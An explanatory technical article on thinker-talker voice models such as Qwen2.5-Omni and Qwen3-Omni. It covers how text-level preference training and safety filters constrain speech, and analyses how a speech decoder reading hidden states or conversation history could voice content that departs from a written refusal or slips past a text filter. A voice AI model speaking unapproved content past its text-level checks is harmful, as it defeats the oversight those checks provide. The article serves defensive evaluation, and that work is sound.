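# Thinker-talker voice models with preference training on the text module

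## How a voice model divides writing from speaking, and what preference training changes

A thinker-talker voice model is an AI system that answers aloud and splits the work between two neural networks. The Thinker, a language model, takes in the user's input and writes the reply as text. The Talker, a smaller model, turns that reply into codes for sound. The Qwen team at Alibaba introduced the design under this name in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Other developers have since adopted it, including the Chinese retailer JD.com with *JoyAI-Talker* (2026).

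Developers teach language models what to say and what to refuse largely by training them on text. In a thinker-talker model, that training is applied to the Thinker, but the Talker produces the speech users hear. How much the training affects that speech depends on what passes between the two modules.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose somebody asks such a model which household cleaners they should never mix. The microphone records the question as a waveform, with thousands of numbers for every second of sound. An audio encoder condenses the waveform into a much shorter series of vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni, each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so a three-second question becomes about 75 vectors. Each vector covers more time in its successors, 80 milliseconds in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 160 in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

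The Thinker processes these vectors much as it would the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a typed question. At each position it computes a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers, and uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system samples one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the Thinker again. The sampled tokens form the text stream ("Never mix bleach with ammonia" and so on).

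A hidden state holds much more information than the token sampled from it. Qwen2.5-Omni chooses among 151,643 regular tokens, so each choice conveys at most about 17 bits. The hidden state determines the probability of every token, including those not sampled, and can also carry some information about the question and how the sentence is likely to continue.

The Talker then produces speech tokens, which are discrete codes for short slices of sound. Many come from a neural codec. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a codec as having an encoder that turns audio into features, a quantiser that replaces the features with entries from a learned codebook, and a decoder that rebuilds the waveform. Some codecs use several codebooks per time step, where the first captures most of the sound and the rest fill in what it missed. Other systems use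 phonetic tokens, which preserve the sequence of speech sounds but drop much of the speaker's individual voice. In both cases, a final module converts the tokens into the waveform that the user hears.

*Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tokeniser that emits about 25 speech tokens a second. People speak two or three words a second, so each word takes roughly ten speech tokens. Most of the choices behind a spoken answer therefore never appear in the text stream.

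Designs differ in what the Talker receives. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker reads the Thinker's hidden states as well as its text. JD.com's Talker receives only symbols from the Thinker: the words, markers for sounds such as a sigh, and an optional written instruction on how to say them. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) defines thinker-talker models as passing both text and intermediate representations to the Talker, which fits Qwen2.5-Omni but not JD.com's system. *STITCH* (2025) covers both designs by specifying text tokens "and/or their continuous representations".

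### Why designers use two modules

Some systems use one network for both writing and speaking, alternating between text tokens and speech tokens in a single sequence, but generating speech can interfere with the text. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Step-Audio-2-mini, on 1,402 spoken mathematics questions. When the model replied in text only, 75.32% of its answers were right. When it also had to speak, the accuracy of its written answers fell to 32.45%. The recordings were the same in both conditions, but in the second, the model predicted its text from a context that included its own speech tokens.

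That drop is surprisingly large, but its size probably varies between models. Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, a similar model, lost 12.41 points in the same comparison. Length may also explain part of Step-Audio's loss, because its 4,096-token limit covered both text and speech, and reading a long worked solution aloud can take thousands of tokens.

A Thinker avoids this problem because only text tokens are fed back into it. Wu and colleagues conclude that separating the Thinker from the Talker preserves the original model's text abilities. They did not isolate the effect, since they included thinker-talker systems only as a reference point and used checkpoints trained by others.

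The split also lets a developer start from an existing language model. Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker began with the weights of the text model Qwen2.5, and JD.com's with those of its own JoyAI-LLM Flash. Some of the text model's abilities may weaken during later training on sound and images. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 47.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 56.3 for the text model of the same size. The gap was smaller for the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni, which scored 85.9 against 86.8 for its text counterpart. A text model's refusals might weaken too, so developers have to check them again in the finished Thinker.

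Splitting the model into a Thinker and a Talker can also reduce delay compared with older voice assistants, which ran a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser one after another. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists high latency among the faults of that arrangement, along with its inability to process anything the transcript leaves out. A Talker can begin on the first words while the Thinker is still writing the later ones. The Qwen team calculate a theoretical wait of 234 milliseconds before the first sound from Qwen3-Omni, which has a 30-billion-parameter Thinker and a 3-billion-parameter Talker. JD.com concedes that handing material between modules makes its system slightly slower than a single network that writes and speaks in one pass.

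The model writes before it speaks mainly because text models learn from far more data than speech models do. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) reports that when models generate both, their text improves first during training and their speech follows, which suggests that the text may serve as a plan for the speech. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that thinker-talker models need careful tuning before their speech matches their text.

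### What preference training does

Preference training makes a model favour outputs ranked better over outputs ranked worse. The method that recurs in voice models is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a way to train directly on ranked pairs, without first building a separate model to score outputs. For any output y, let g(y) be the amount by which its log-probability under the model in training exceeds its log-probability under a fixed reference model:

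$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training widens the gap between g for the better output and g for the worse one, by lowering this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the better output and y_l the worse one. 𝒟 is the dataset of such triples, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to output y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The positive number β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and log is the natural logarithm.

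For a request for a dangerous recipe, y_w could be a refusal and y_l the recipe. At the start, the two models assign the same probability to any given output, so g is 0 for both outputs and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the recipe, with β = 0.1 the term inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each step makes the refusal more likely and the recipe less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

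Training differentiates this loss only with respect to θ. If θ stands for the Thinker's weights, the Talker's weights do not change.

A similar limit applies to tokens. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, and Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, write it out for a reply with L text tokens y^T and M speech tokens y^S:

$$\log P_\theta(y^T,y^S\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta(y^T_i\mid c^T_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_\theta(y^S_j\mid c^S_j)$$

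Each c is the context the model uses to predict that token. When the ranked outputs are text, or the developer masks out the speech tokens, only the first sum enters the loss, so the training does not rank any speech token above another.

The sound can still change, because a Talker with untouched weights will voice a refusal once the Thinker writes one. This is how text training is meant to affect what the user hears. If one network handles both kinds of token, an update for the text also moves weights that help produce the speech, and Chen and colleagues warn that such updates can disturb it. If the Talker reads hidden states, training on text alters those too, but the loss constrains them only through the text probabilities that the Thinker computes from them, not through anything else a Talker might extract.

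Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that better text does not always mean better speech. They trained Step-Audio-2-mini to write better answers while speaking, with an added term to keep its speech predictions stable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they converted to audio, written accuracy rose from 39.50% to 56.86%, while spoken accuracy fell slightly, from 36.16% to 35.25%. However, they used distillation (training on a stronger model's predictions) rather than DPO, and the network shares its weights between text and speech. The token budget may also have cut some spoken solutions short again.

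### Content training and delivery training

Several Talkers receive preference training, as Thinkers do, but for a different purpose. Content training is post-training whose examples or rewards depend on what the model says, including refusals. In delivery training, they depend on how the model speaks the words: accuracy, pauses, naturalness and tone. The same DPO formula works for both, because the output y can be a written reply or a sequence of speech tokens.

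| Source | Post-training of the Thinker | Post-training of the Talker |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* | Instruction tuning | DPO on speech samples ranked by word error rate and pause errors, then tuning for particular voices |
| *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* | Instruction tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning with rule-based and model-judged rewards | DPO on multilingual speech pairs, for stability, then tuning for a particular voice |
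| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | Distillation, then reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations | DPO on human-annotated pairs, rule-based rewards, then tuning for a particular voice |
| *JoyAI-Talker* | Supervised tuning, then DPO on written replies | Supervised tuning |

Qwen2.5-Omni's row is almost the reverse of what one would expect, since its team describes preference training only for the voice. One of the two criteria for that training is word error rate (WER), the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference text. A Talker with a low WER reads its script accurately, whether the Thinker has written a refusal or a harmful answer.

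Content training is not always about safety. In JD.com's DPO stage for the Thinker, judges score replies on correctness, clarity and compliance with instructions, and the company does not list harmfulness among the criteria. The ranked replies are text even when the prompts are spoken, so this stage never scores the Talker's output.

### When speech can depend on more than the text

The main question is whether a speech decoder, meaning any module that produces speech tokens from a language model's output, can voice content that was never approved in text training. A departure is a case in which the spoken words differ from the text stream of the same reply. Some departures are almost inevitable because every speech synthesiser occasionally misreads something, so what they can depend on matters more than whether they occur.

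Write X for the user's request and everything before it, T for the text of the reply and S for the speech. If the decoder receives only T, and its voice settings and random sampling do not depend on the request, then

$$P(S\mid T,X)=P(S\mid T).$$

If a speech decoder receives only the text, the request can affect the speech only through that text. Suppose one person asks for a nerve agent recipe and another asks for a neighbour's bank password, and both get the written reply "I can't help with that." The decoder has the same distribution of sounds for both. It might garble the sentence, but how it departs from the text cannot depend on anything the text leaves out, so it cannot supply the recipe to one person and the password to the other.

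The guarantee is limited because the text itself can contain information from the request, for instance when the reply quotes the question or uses an odd spelling that looks harmless on the page but sounds like something else. T also includes any speaking instructions passed to the decoder, so anyone who inspects the text needs to inspect those too.

If the decoder also reads the hidden states H, the distribution of speech becomes P(S | T, H). Because H depends on X, two requests with identical written replies can lead to different speech. Access to the conversation history, which Qwen3-Omni's Talker has, creates the same possibility even without hidden states from the reply, because the history includes the request. The architecture therefore allows the decoder to use this extra information to change the words, but that doesn't show that it does. JD.com calls its own symbolic interface an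 "information bottleneck" and counts it as a limitation because the user's pitch and hesitations cannot affect the voice, but the same bottleneck helps keep speech within the approved text.

Simple bookkeeping puts a ceiling on the overall risk. Every unsafe spoken reply has either an unsafe text or a safe one, so

$$P(\text{unsafe speech})\le P(\text{unsafe text})+P(\text{speech is unsafe though its text is safe}).$$

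The first term on the right is the unsafe response rate of the text, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse in writing. The second is the joint probability, over all the harmful requests, that the text is safe and the speech is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that the text is unsafe for 10 in 1,000 requests and that the speech is unsafe despite a safe text for 1 in 1,000. Unsafe speech then occurs for at most 11 in 1,000 requests. If better content training makes unsafe text ten times rarer, this upper bound drops to 2 in 1,000, and half of it comes from the speech decoder. More work on the text cannot lower the bound below 1 in 1,000 unless it also changes the second term.

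The inequality holds for every design, but the design affects how a tester can measure the second term. If the decoder reads only text, the tester can feed it many safe replies and listen for departures, whatever requests led to those replies. If the decoder also reads hidden states or the history, the tester has to run the whole model on harmful requests, because an average departure rate of 1 in 1,000 could hide one type of request that causes a departure every time, and an attacker who found it could keep using it.

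### Different words, extra words and tone

One way a voice can depart from its text is by speaking different words. The Qwen team list skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers among the problems that arise when text and speech tokens run at mismatched rates. Most such slips are harmless, but dropping "never" from advice about bleach can be harmful. Word error rate (WER) is a poor guide to this harm because it counts every word equally. In a twenty-word sentence, dropping either "never" or "the" gives a WER of 5%.

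The talker can also speak extra words, for example by carrying on after the text has ended. It could speak a whole unapproved answer this way while the text showed only a refusal. Insertions raise the word error rate (WER), so anyone who transcribed the audio and compared it with the text stream would find them.

Tone is harder to catch. Speech adds emotion and emphasis to the words, and Arora and colleagues give sarcasm as an example of delivery that can reverse a sentence's plain meaning. A sarcastic refusal has a WER of zero and does not count as a departure, because every word matches. JD.com's Thinker can record some of the tone by writing a speaking instruction or inserting a marker for laughter or a sigh. When the Thinker writes no instruction, the Talker infers a style from the context, and the only way to find out which style it used is to listen.

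## Qwen2.5-Omni: a speech decoder that reads hidden states and text

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Omni in March 2025. Its Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states, the text that the Thinker has sampled and the whole conversation so far. Tone is one reason why it receives more than text. How these inputs affect the speech depends on how the code combines them and on what the Talker learned in training. The model's successor, Qwen3-Omni, no longer passes on the hidden states of the reply.

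### What the Talker receives

For each text token of the reply, the Talker receives the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, and the hidden state that the Thinker's last layer computes at that position. The Talker also shares the Thinker's conversation history, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any earlier turns and the user's current question. It uses all of this, along with the speech tokens it has already produced, to predict the next speech token. The module that converts speech tokens into a waveform uses only a short window of them at a time, so playback can start before the reply is complete.

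The Qwen team say the Talker needs the Thinker's hidden states because it starts speaking before the Thinker has finished generating the text, so it has to set its tone without the whole sentence. A reply that begins "Your test results are back" calls for a different tone depending on what comes next, and the hidden states can indicate what is likely to follow.

The Talker needs the sampled tokens as well because hidden states mostly group words by meaning, and words with similar meanings can sound nothing alike. Suppose the Thinker gives "doctor" a probability of 50% and "physician" 45%. The hidden state that produced those probabilities is the same whichever word the system samples, so the Talker needs the sampled token's embedding to determine which word to pronounce.

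If that is right, a Talker would struggle to recover, word for word, an answer that the Thinker did not write. This is only mildly reassuring, because LLaMA-Omni, another voice model, produces intelligible speech from hidden states alone, and dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a synonym replaces a word.

### How the released code combines the inputs

The public code for the model shows exactly how the two vectors enter the Talker. BakerBunker (2025) submitted it, with co-authors from Alibaba, to the open-source library Transformers, whose maintainers merged it on 14 April 2025. The code simply adds the vectors together. To predict speech token k, the Talker takes in

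$$u_k = W\,(c_{k-1} + e_k + h_k) + b$$

Here e_k is the embedding of the k-th token of the reply, and h_k is the Thinker's final hidden state at that token. c_{k−1} is the embedding of the speech token the Talker has just produced, or of a start marker when k = 1. W and b are a learned matrix and offset that convert the sum to the Talker's vector size. In the 7-billion-parameter version, e_k and h_k each have 3,584 entries.

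The Talker therefore has no input that carries only the text. It can probably learn to distinguish the parts of the sum, since token embeddings come from a fixed list, but the addition doesn't give the text priority over the rest.

The hidden state h_k depends on token k, and the Thinker uses it to predict token k + 1. The Talker therefore receives the current token and a prediction of the next one at each step.

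The formula also implies that the Talker receives one text token for every speech token it produces. A spoken word can take about ten speech tokens, and at that rate the Talker receives all of a seven-token reply before it finishes the first word. The code then supplies a vector that marks the end of the text, followed by the same padding vector at every step until the speech ends. For most of a short reply, the Talker therefore receives no new text and has to track how much of the sentence it has spoken. The Qwen team present the lack of word-by-word alignment as an advantage because it makes training data easier to prepare.

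The Talker stops generating speech when it predicts its own end marker or reaches a length limit, which users can set separately from the Thinker's. Nothing in this loop stops it when the text ends, so it has to learn to stop after the last written word.

The Talker processes the prompt before any of the reply. Each position in the prompt is again the sum of an embedding and a hidden state, and some of these positions come from the recording of the user's question.

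Some evidence suggests that this context affects the voice. The documentation for BakerBunker's code tells users who want audio to keep a fixed system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, "a virtual human". It warns that audio may not work as expected with any other prompt. The warning does not cover text output, and the system prompt is not part of the reply, so the speech seems to depend on something that a decoder given only the reply's text would not receive. The Talker probably trained mostly with that prompt and performs worse without it. The warning also concerns malfunctioning audio, which is very different from speech that contains unapproved words.

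### Post-training of the Thinker

The Qwen team describe only instruction fine-tuning for the Thinker, on conversations that involve text, images, audio and mixtures of these. This trains the model to reproduce example replies, which can include refusals, but doesn't give it worse replies to rank below them. Some of the Thinker's refusals may also come from Qwen2.5, which has both base and instruction-tuned versions.

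Other developers can add their own content training without loading the Talker. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.qwen2_5_omni.model* describes a training tool that trains only the Thinker and drops the Talker and the waveform module from the checkpoint. If a developer uses this tool to teach the Thinker more refusals and then reattaches the original Talker, the Talker will receive the new refusals as text, along with hidden states from a Thinker it wasn't trained with. The Talker may well read text aloud as it did before, but the developer would have to test the speech to find out.

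### Post-training of the Talker

The Talker goes through three training stages. In the first, speech continuation, it learns to predict the next speech token in recorded replies from a large set of dialogues. The dialogue context lets it learn which emotion or accent suits a reply, as well as how to pronounce it. The Talker also picks up accidental patterns from this kind of imitation, so the team took steps to stop it from associating particular voices with rare patterns in the text.

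Preference training comes next because some transcripts in the speech data do not match their recordings, and some speakers mispronounce words. A Talker that imitates this data learns to depart from its text sometimes, which the Qwen team calls hallucination.

They use DPO to correct this. For each request, written response and reference recording, they collect speech sequences generated for that response and score them by WER and errors in pausing at punctuation. A sequence with a good score becomes the better output, y_w, and one with a poor score becomes the worse output, y_l. Because the text is part of the prompt x, the loss compares only the probabilities of speech tokens.

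The last stage is speaker fine-tuning, which gives the Talker particular voices and makes it sound more natural. The released 7-billion-parameter model has two voices, Chelsie and Ethan.

The one preference stage that the team document for Qwen2.5-Omni is therefore on the Talker, and it concerns delivery.

The reward only measures how closely the speech matches the text, so it can penalize a refusal. Suppose the written response is a 60-word set of dangerous instructions. In one speech sample the Talker reads it perfectly, and in another it breaks off at once and says "I can't help with that." The second sample gets almost every word wrong, so DPO makes the dangerous reading more likely and the spoken refusal less likely. If the written response is a refusal and the Talker adds dangerous instructions in one sample, the same reward favours the sample with only the refusal. In both cases, DPO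 on word error rate trains the Talker to follow the text. This makes content training in the Thinker more effective at controlling the voice, but it doesn't teach the Talker to catch the Thinker's mistakes.

Like any measure based on WER, the reward can miss a small but dangerous slip or a sarcastic tone, although the pause score might detect sarcasm that changes the rhythm. DPO also ranks only the speech sequences in its dataset, so training never directly marks a kind of departure as worse if none of those sequences contain it.

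### What the error rates measure

The Qwen team used seed-tts-eval, a standard test of speech synthesis, to measure the effect of DPO. According to *TouchTTS* (2024), a paper on another speech synthesiser, the test has 2,000 Chinese samples, 1,000 English samples and a hard set of 400 sentences with patterns such as repeated words and tongue twisters. The system reads each text aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes the result, and a program compares the transcript with the original. The usual protocol, which *TTSonic* (2026) follows, counts wrong words for the English set and wrong characters for the Chinese and hard sets.

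| Test set | Error rate before DPO | Error rate after DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70% | 1.42% | 16% |
| English | 2.72% | 2.33% | 14% |
| Hard | 7.97% | 6.54% | 18% |

In English, the improvement amounts to about four fewer errors per thousand words. This modest gain is what one would expect from training on a reward so close to the test score. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* shows that reinforcement learning similarly lowered the error rate of Seed-TTS, a conventional speech synthesiser, from 1.11% to 1.00% in Chinese and from 2.24% to 1.94% in English. The report also lists Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at 0.99% in Chinese and 1.26% in English, so Qwen2.5-Omni's scores are no longer among the best.

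Some of the remaining errors may come from the speech recogniser. *TouchTTS* gives an extreme case in which a voice pronounces everything correctly but the recogniser transcribes it all as homophones, producing an error rate of 100%. Its developers measure pronunciation errors instead.

A bigger limitation, when asking what a voice model can say, is that seed-tts-eval supplies the text. The Thinker does not compose a reply, and the context contains no harmful request for the Talker to draw on. A low score shows that the Talker can read a given sentence accurately, even a tongue twister. It is weak evidence about whether speech would depart from the text in dialogue, and weaker still when the text refuses a request in the conversation history.

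A dialogue test would compare the speech with the model's own text. In *TELEVAL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that models which generate both may produce different content in each, and their test of Chinese spoken conversation checks for this. They transcribe the spoken reply, normalise the transcript and the text in the same way, and subtract the error rate between them from 1 to get a consistency score. TELEVAL also has a task on safety and morality, but judges score the content of replies from their text. A harmful remark that appeared only in the audio would not change the safety score and would only slightly lower a consistency score averaged over many replies.

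The same comparison can reveal whether the Talker is too weak. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open thinker-talker model whose developers transcribed the Talker's speech and compared it with the Thinker's text. They also tried narrower Talkers and concluded that a Talker cannot be very narrow, even though the Thinker supplies the plan for what to say. A Talker that is too small could garble a refusal without drawing anything harmful from the hidden states, so a tester who finds extra or altered words still has to work out where they came from.

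### A refusal followed through the model

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" The Thinker writes "I can't help with that." Say that the question lasts three seconds and that the tokeniser splits the refusal into seven tokens. The following inputs reach the Talker:

| Input | When it arrives | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and embeddings for the system prompt and any earlier turns | Before the first speech token | Instructions and previous conversation |
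| About 75 positions from the recorded question | Before the first speech token | The harmful request and the user's tone of voice |
| A marker for the chosen voice | Before the first speech token | Which voice to use |
| Embeddings of the seven reply tokens | One for each of the first seven speech tokens | The words of the refusal |
| Hidden states at the same seven tokens | Together with those embeddings | Forecasts of the next token, and possibly other information about the request |
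| An end-of-text vector, then padding | From the eighth speech token onwards | The fact that the text has ended |
| The Talker's own earlier speech tokens | At every step after the first | What it has said so far |

The refusal takes up seven positions and the question about 75. The last hidden state before the reply may be the most revealing, because the Thinker uses it to choose the first word. If the Thinker gave "I" a probability of 70% and "Sure" 20%, that hidden state encodes both probabilities, while the text stream contains only "I". But the hidden states may not contain a finished set of instructions for the Talker to read out, because the Thinker may never have worked out an answer in detail. The Talker, which is the smaller model, would then have to fill in what was missing.

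If the Thinker wrote a refusal but the Talker spoke different words, the Thinker's instruction fine-tuning would not penalise the mismatch. The written refusal matches the training target, and the loss does not include the speech.

Speech continuation training would penalise the Talker for departing from this refusal if the training data contained a recording of it in a similar context. The loss falls as the Talker gives more probability to the recorded speech tokens, which leaves less for any alternative. In ordinary next-token training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct recording up to that point, so it isn't trained to return to the text after departing from it. Speaker fine-tuning on recorded replies would have a similar effect and the same limitation.

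DPO is the stage that would penalise the departure most directly, since it ranks whole speech sequences against the text. If the Talker read the five-word refusal and then added 40 words of instructions, the WER would be 800%, and the sample would rank below almost any other. If the Talker said "I can help with that", the one wrong word would give a WER of 20%, and only if the recogniser distinguished "can" from "can't". In either case, the training could rank the sample as worse only if it occurred in the DPO dataset. The Qwen team do not describe searching for prompts on which the Talker departs from a refusal.

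Since the code is public, anyone could run that search. A tester could force the Thinker to write the same refusal after the question about the neighbour's house and after a harmless one, then transcribe the speech from each. Because the written reply would be identical, a consistent difference in the spoken words would have to come from the hidden states or the history. One run of each would not be enough, because the speech can vary even when the text does not. The example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* turns random sampling off for the Thinker and on for the Talker. If the Talker departed from the refusal in 1% of runs, 300 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one departure.

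## Qwen3-Omni: the reply reaches the speech decoder as text

Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025. Its predecessor's Talker received a hidden state with every token of the reply, but the new Talker receives the reply only as text tokens. It still receives hidden states for the user's audio, images and video, and still has access to the earlier conversation. The written reply therefore makes up much more of the Talker's input than before.

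In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the Qwen team say they pass the reply to the Talker as text because they consider tokens and embeddings "effectively information-equivalent" for text. They kept the audio and visual features because the Talker needs them to fit its speech to other sounds and images, for instance to preserve a speaker's rhythm and timbre in translation. They add that external modules such as safety filters can now change the Thinker's text before the Talker reads it.

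### Whether tokens carry the same information as hidden states

The claim is right or wrong depending on which vectors it covers. For the k-th token of the reply, t_k, the Thinker has an embedding e_k and, at any given layer, a hidden state h_k:

$$e_k=E[t_k],\qquad h_k=f(X,t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

E is the embedding table, X is the request and everything before it, and f is the Thinker's computation up to that layer. If no two rows of the table are the same, the token and its embedding determine each other, so they are equivalent.

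A deep hidden state is not equivalent to its token because f mixes in the context. The same refusal therefore has different hidden states after different requests.

A better defence of the claim is that X and the tokens of the reply together determine every hidden state, because f involves no random choices. In a typed conversation, a Talker with access to all the text therefore has all the information in principle. In practice, it would have to redo the Thinker's work with a much smaller network. For each token, the Thinker activates about 3 billion of its weights and the Talker about 0.3 billion.

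Suppose a user types a difficult chemistry question and the Thinker declines to answer. The Thinker's hidden states might contain part of an answer that it computed but did not write. Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives the question but not those hidden states, so it would have to work out the answer itself. Withholding the hidden states therefore makes the system safer, even though they are computed from the question and, in a strict information-theoretic sense, add nothing to it.

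The claim also doesn't explain why the team could do without the hidden states. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker already received the embeddings, and the team had added hidden states to help it anticipate the tone of an unfinished sentence. They report no controlled comparison of the two designs. On seed-tts-eval, the error rate fell from Qwen2.5-Omni's 2.33% to 1.39% in English and from 1.42% to 1.07% in Chinese, but the codec, training data and model size changed too. A Talker can evidently pronounce text accurately without the reply's hidden states, but it is unclear how much it loses in tone.

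### Where a safety filter fits and what it costs

In Qwen3-Omni, a filter that replaces part of a reply only has to supply different tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it would also have had to run the Thinker again on the new text, because the Talker needed a matching hidden state for each token.

According to the software company Red Hat (2026), the open-source program vLLM-Omni runs the model as a chain of stages, with functions between them that transform the data and pass it on. A developer could therefore put a filter in the function between the Thinker and the Talker. According to vLLM (2026), the project that develops the program, the first hand-off carries the embeddings and hidden states for the prompt, and each later one carries only the embedding of a new token. The filter would hold back the new tokens until it reached a decision, then pass on embeddings for whatever text it approved.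 The Qwen team say the design allows such filtering but do not describe a filter of their own.

Qwen3-Omni's latency figures give a rough idea of how much delay a filter would add. With one user, the Thinker generates 75 tokens a second. A filter that waits for a complete 20-token sentence needs 19 more tokens after the first, which adds about 253 milliseconds to the theoretical latency of 234 milliseconds. With six simultaneous users, the Thinker slows to 53 tokens a second for each. The table applies the same calculation to a longer reply. It leaves out the filter's running time, which would add to every delay except those in the first row.

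| What the filter waits for | First sound, one user | First sound, six users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 0.23 s | 1.17 s |
| A 20-token sentence | 0.49 s | 1.53 s |
| A whole reply of 150 tokens | 2.22 s | 3.98 s |

A delay of a quarter of a second is noticeable but tolerable in conversation, while two seconds is awkward. vLLM's tests showed a similar difference under heavier load, with 64 requests at once. The average wait for the first sound was 2,790 milliseconds when each stage waited for the previous one to finish and 655 milliseconds when the stages overlapped. The difference overstates the delay that a filter reading whole replies would add, because in the slower arrangement the waveform module also waited for all of the Talker's output.

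Filtering by sentence is faster but riskier, because the filter may approve a harmless opening before the Thinker has generated the harmful part. The risk shrinks quickly after the first sentence. Speaking 20 tokens takes about six seconds, during which the Thinker can generate another 450. If the system holds back the second sentence until the Talker needs it, the filter can usually check the rest of the reply first.

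A text filter cannot catch speech that departs from the text, because the filter runs before the Talker produces audio. To catch it, the system would have to transcribe the audio before playing it. Qwen3-Omni can play each 80-millisecond frame as soon as the Talker produces it, so checking the audio first would lose some of the speed the team designed for.

### What still bypasses the reply text

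The Talker has two other sources of information about the request: the text of the conversation, including any typed question, and the features that the Thinker computes from the user's audio and video. A three-second spoken question produces about 38 feature vectors, and editing the reply changes none of them.

In the released code, the setting accept_hidden_layer selects the layer that supplies these features. Hugging Face's documentation for the code, *Qwen3-Omni-MOE* (2025), gives a default of 18. One developer's configuration file on Hugging Face, for a model with the same architecture, sets it to 24 and gives the Thinker 48 layers. Both layers are well before the last, which supplied the hidden states in Qwen2.5-Omni. By the middle of the network, a vector at an audio position can already combine the sound with the words around it and with earlier parts of the conversation.

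The features of a spoken question cannot include anything from the reply. An adapted copy of the Thinker's code on GitCode (2025) uses causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The Thinker therefore finishes computing these features before it writes the first word of its answer. They may reflect what the user wants and perhaps some early processing of the request, but not the alternatives the Thinker evaluates while writing.

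Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker also received the Thinker's hidden state from the position just before the reply, which the Thinker used to choose the reply's first word. In the chat format, that position holds a text token marking the start of the assistant's turn. If Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives only embeddings at text positions, as the Qwen team describe, it no longer receives that hidden state.

In the figure caption, the team writes that the Talker receives "high-level representations directly from Thinker", with no exception for text, but their prose excludes the Thinker's high-level text representations. The caption would fit Qwen2.5-Omni better, and the team may have kept the old wording. Red Hat also describes the Talker as generating codes from the Thinker's hidden states. The hand-offs in vLLM-Omni support the prose, since they include hidden states for the prompt but only an embedding for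 each new reply token.

Traces of text that a filter removed can still reach the Talker in a later turn. Suppose the Thinker writes dangerous instructions and the filter replaces them with a refusal, which the Talker reads out. If the instructions remain in the Thinker's history, the Thinker will draw on them when it processes the user's next spoken question. The features of that question go to the Talker and can carry traces of the instructions. To prevent this, the system has to replace the instructions with the refusal in the Thinker's history too, and recompute anything it stored from the original text.

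In ordinary use, Qwen3-Omni does not meet the condition that the request can affect the speech only through the reply. But in a typed conversation, the Talker receives only text that a person can read. An operator could also limit the Talker's input to the approved reply and a fixed instruction to read it aloud. The request could then affect the speech only through the approved reply, but the voice would no longer adapt to the user's.

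### Different training for the words and the voice

The Thinker's post-training has three stages. The first is light fine-tuning on example conversations in text, images, audio and mixtures of these. The second is distillation, in which the Thinker learns from replies that stronger models wrote, then writes its own replies and adjusts its token probabilities towards those of a larger Qwen3 text model. If the prompts include harmful requests, the Thinker can learn the larger model's refusals by matching its probabilities.

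The last stage uses GSPO, a reinforcement learning method, with two kinds of reward. Fixed rules score tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A language model judges the other tasks, using a reference answer where one exists. Qwen3 judges general tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL, which can process images, judges visual ones.

The Talker has four stages of its own:

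1. It learns to map its inputs to speech from hundreds of millions of speech samples with multimodal context.
2. It continues training on cleaner data, to reduce the hallucinations that noisy samples caused, and practises on longer inputs.
3. DPO on pairs of multilingual speech samples makes its output more stable.
4. Fine-tuning on particular speakers gives it its voices and makes them more natural and expressive.

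The team do not explain how they ranked the speech samples for DPO, although they did for Qwen2.5-Omni. They also do not identify any safety data for either module, and they mention no refusal examples, reward for harmlessness or judge that checks for danger. Some safety data may be in the general conversation data or reach the Thinker through distillation, but an outsider cannot tell how much, or whether any of it is spoken.

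The only reported safety result is a score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests included in a test suite for voice assistants. A higher score means more refusals. The standard 30-billion-parameter model scored 99.3, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 97.2, so the reasoning version's unsafe response rate was four times as high (2.8% against 0.7%). Qwen2.5-Omni had already scored 99.2, so the new post-training had little room to improve the score.

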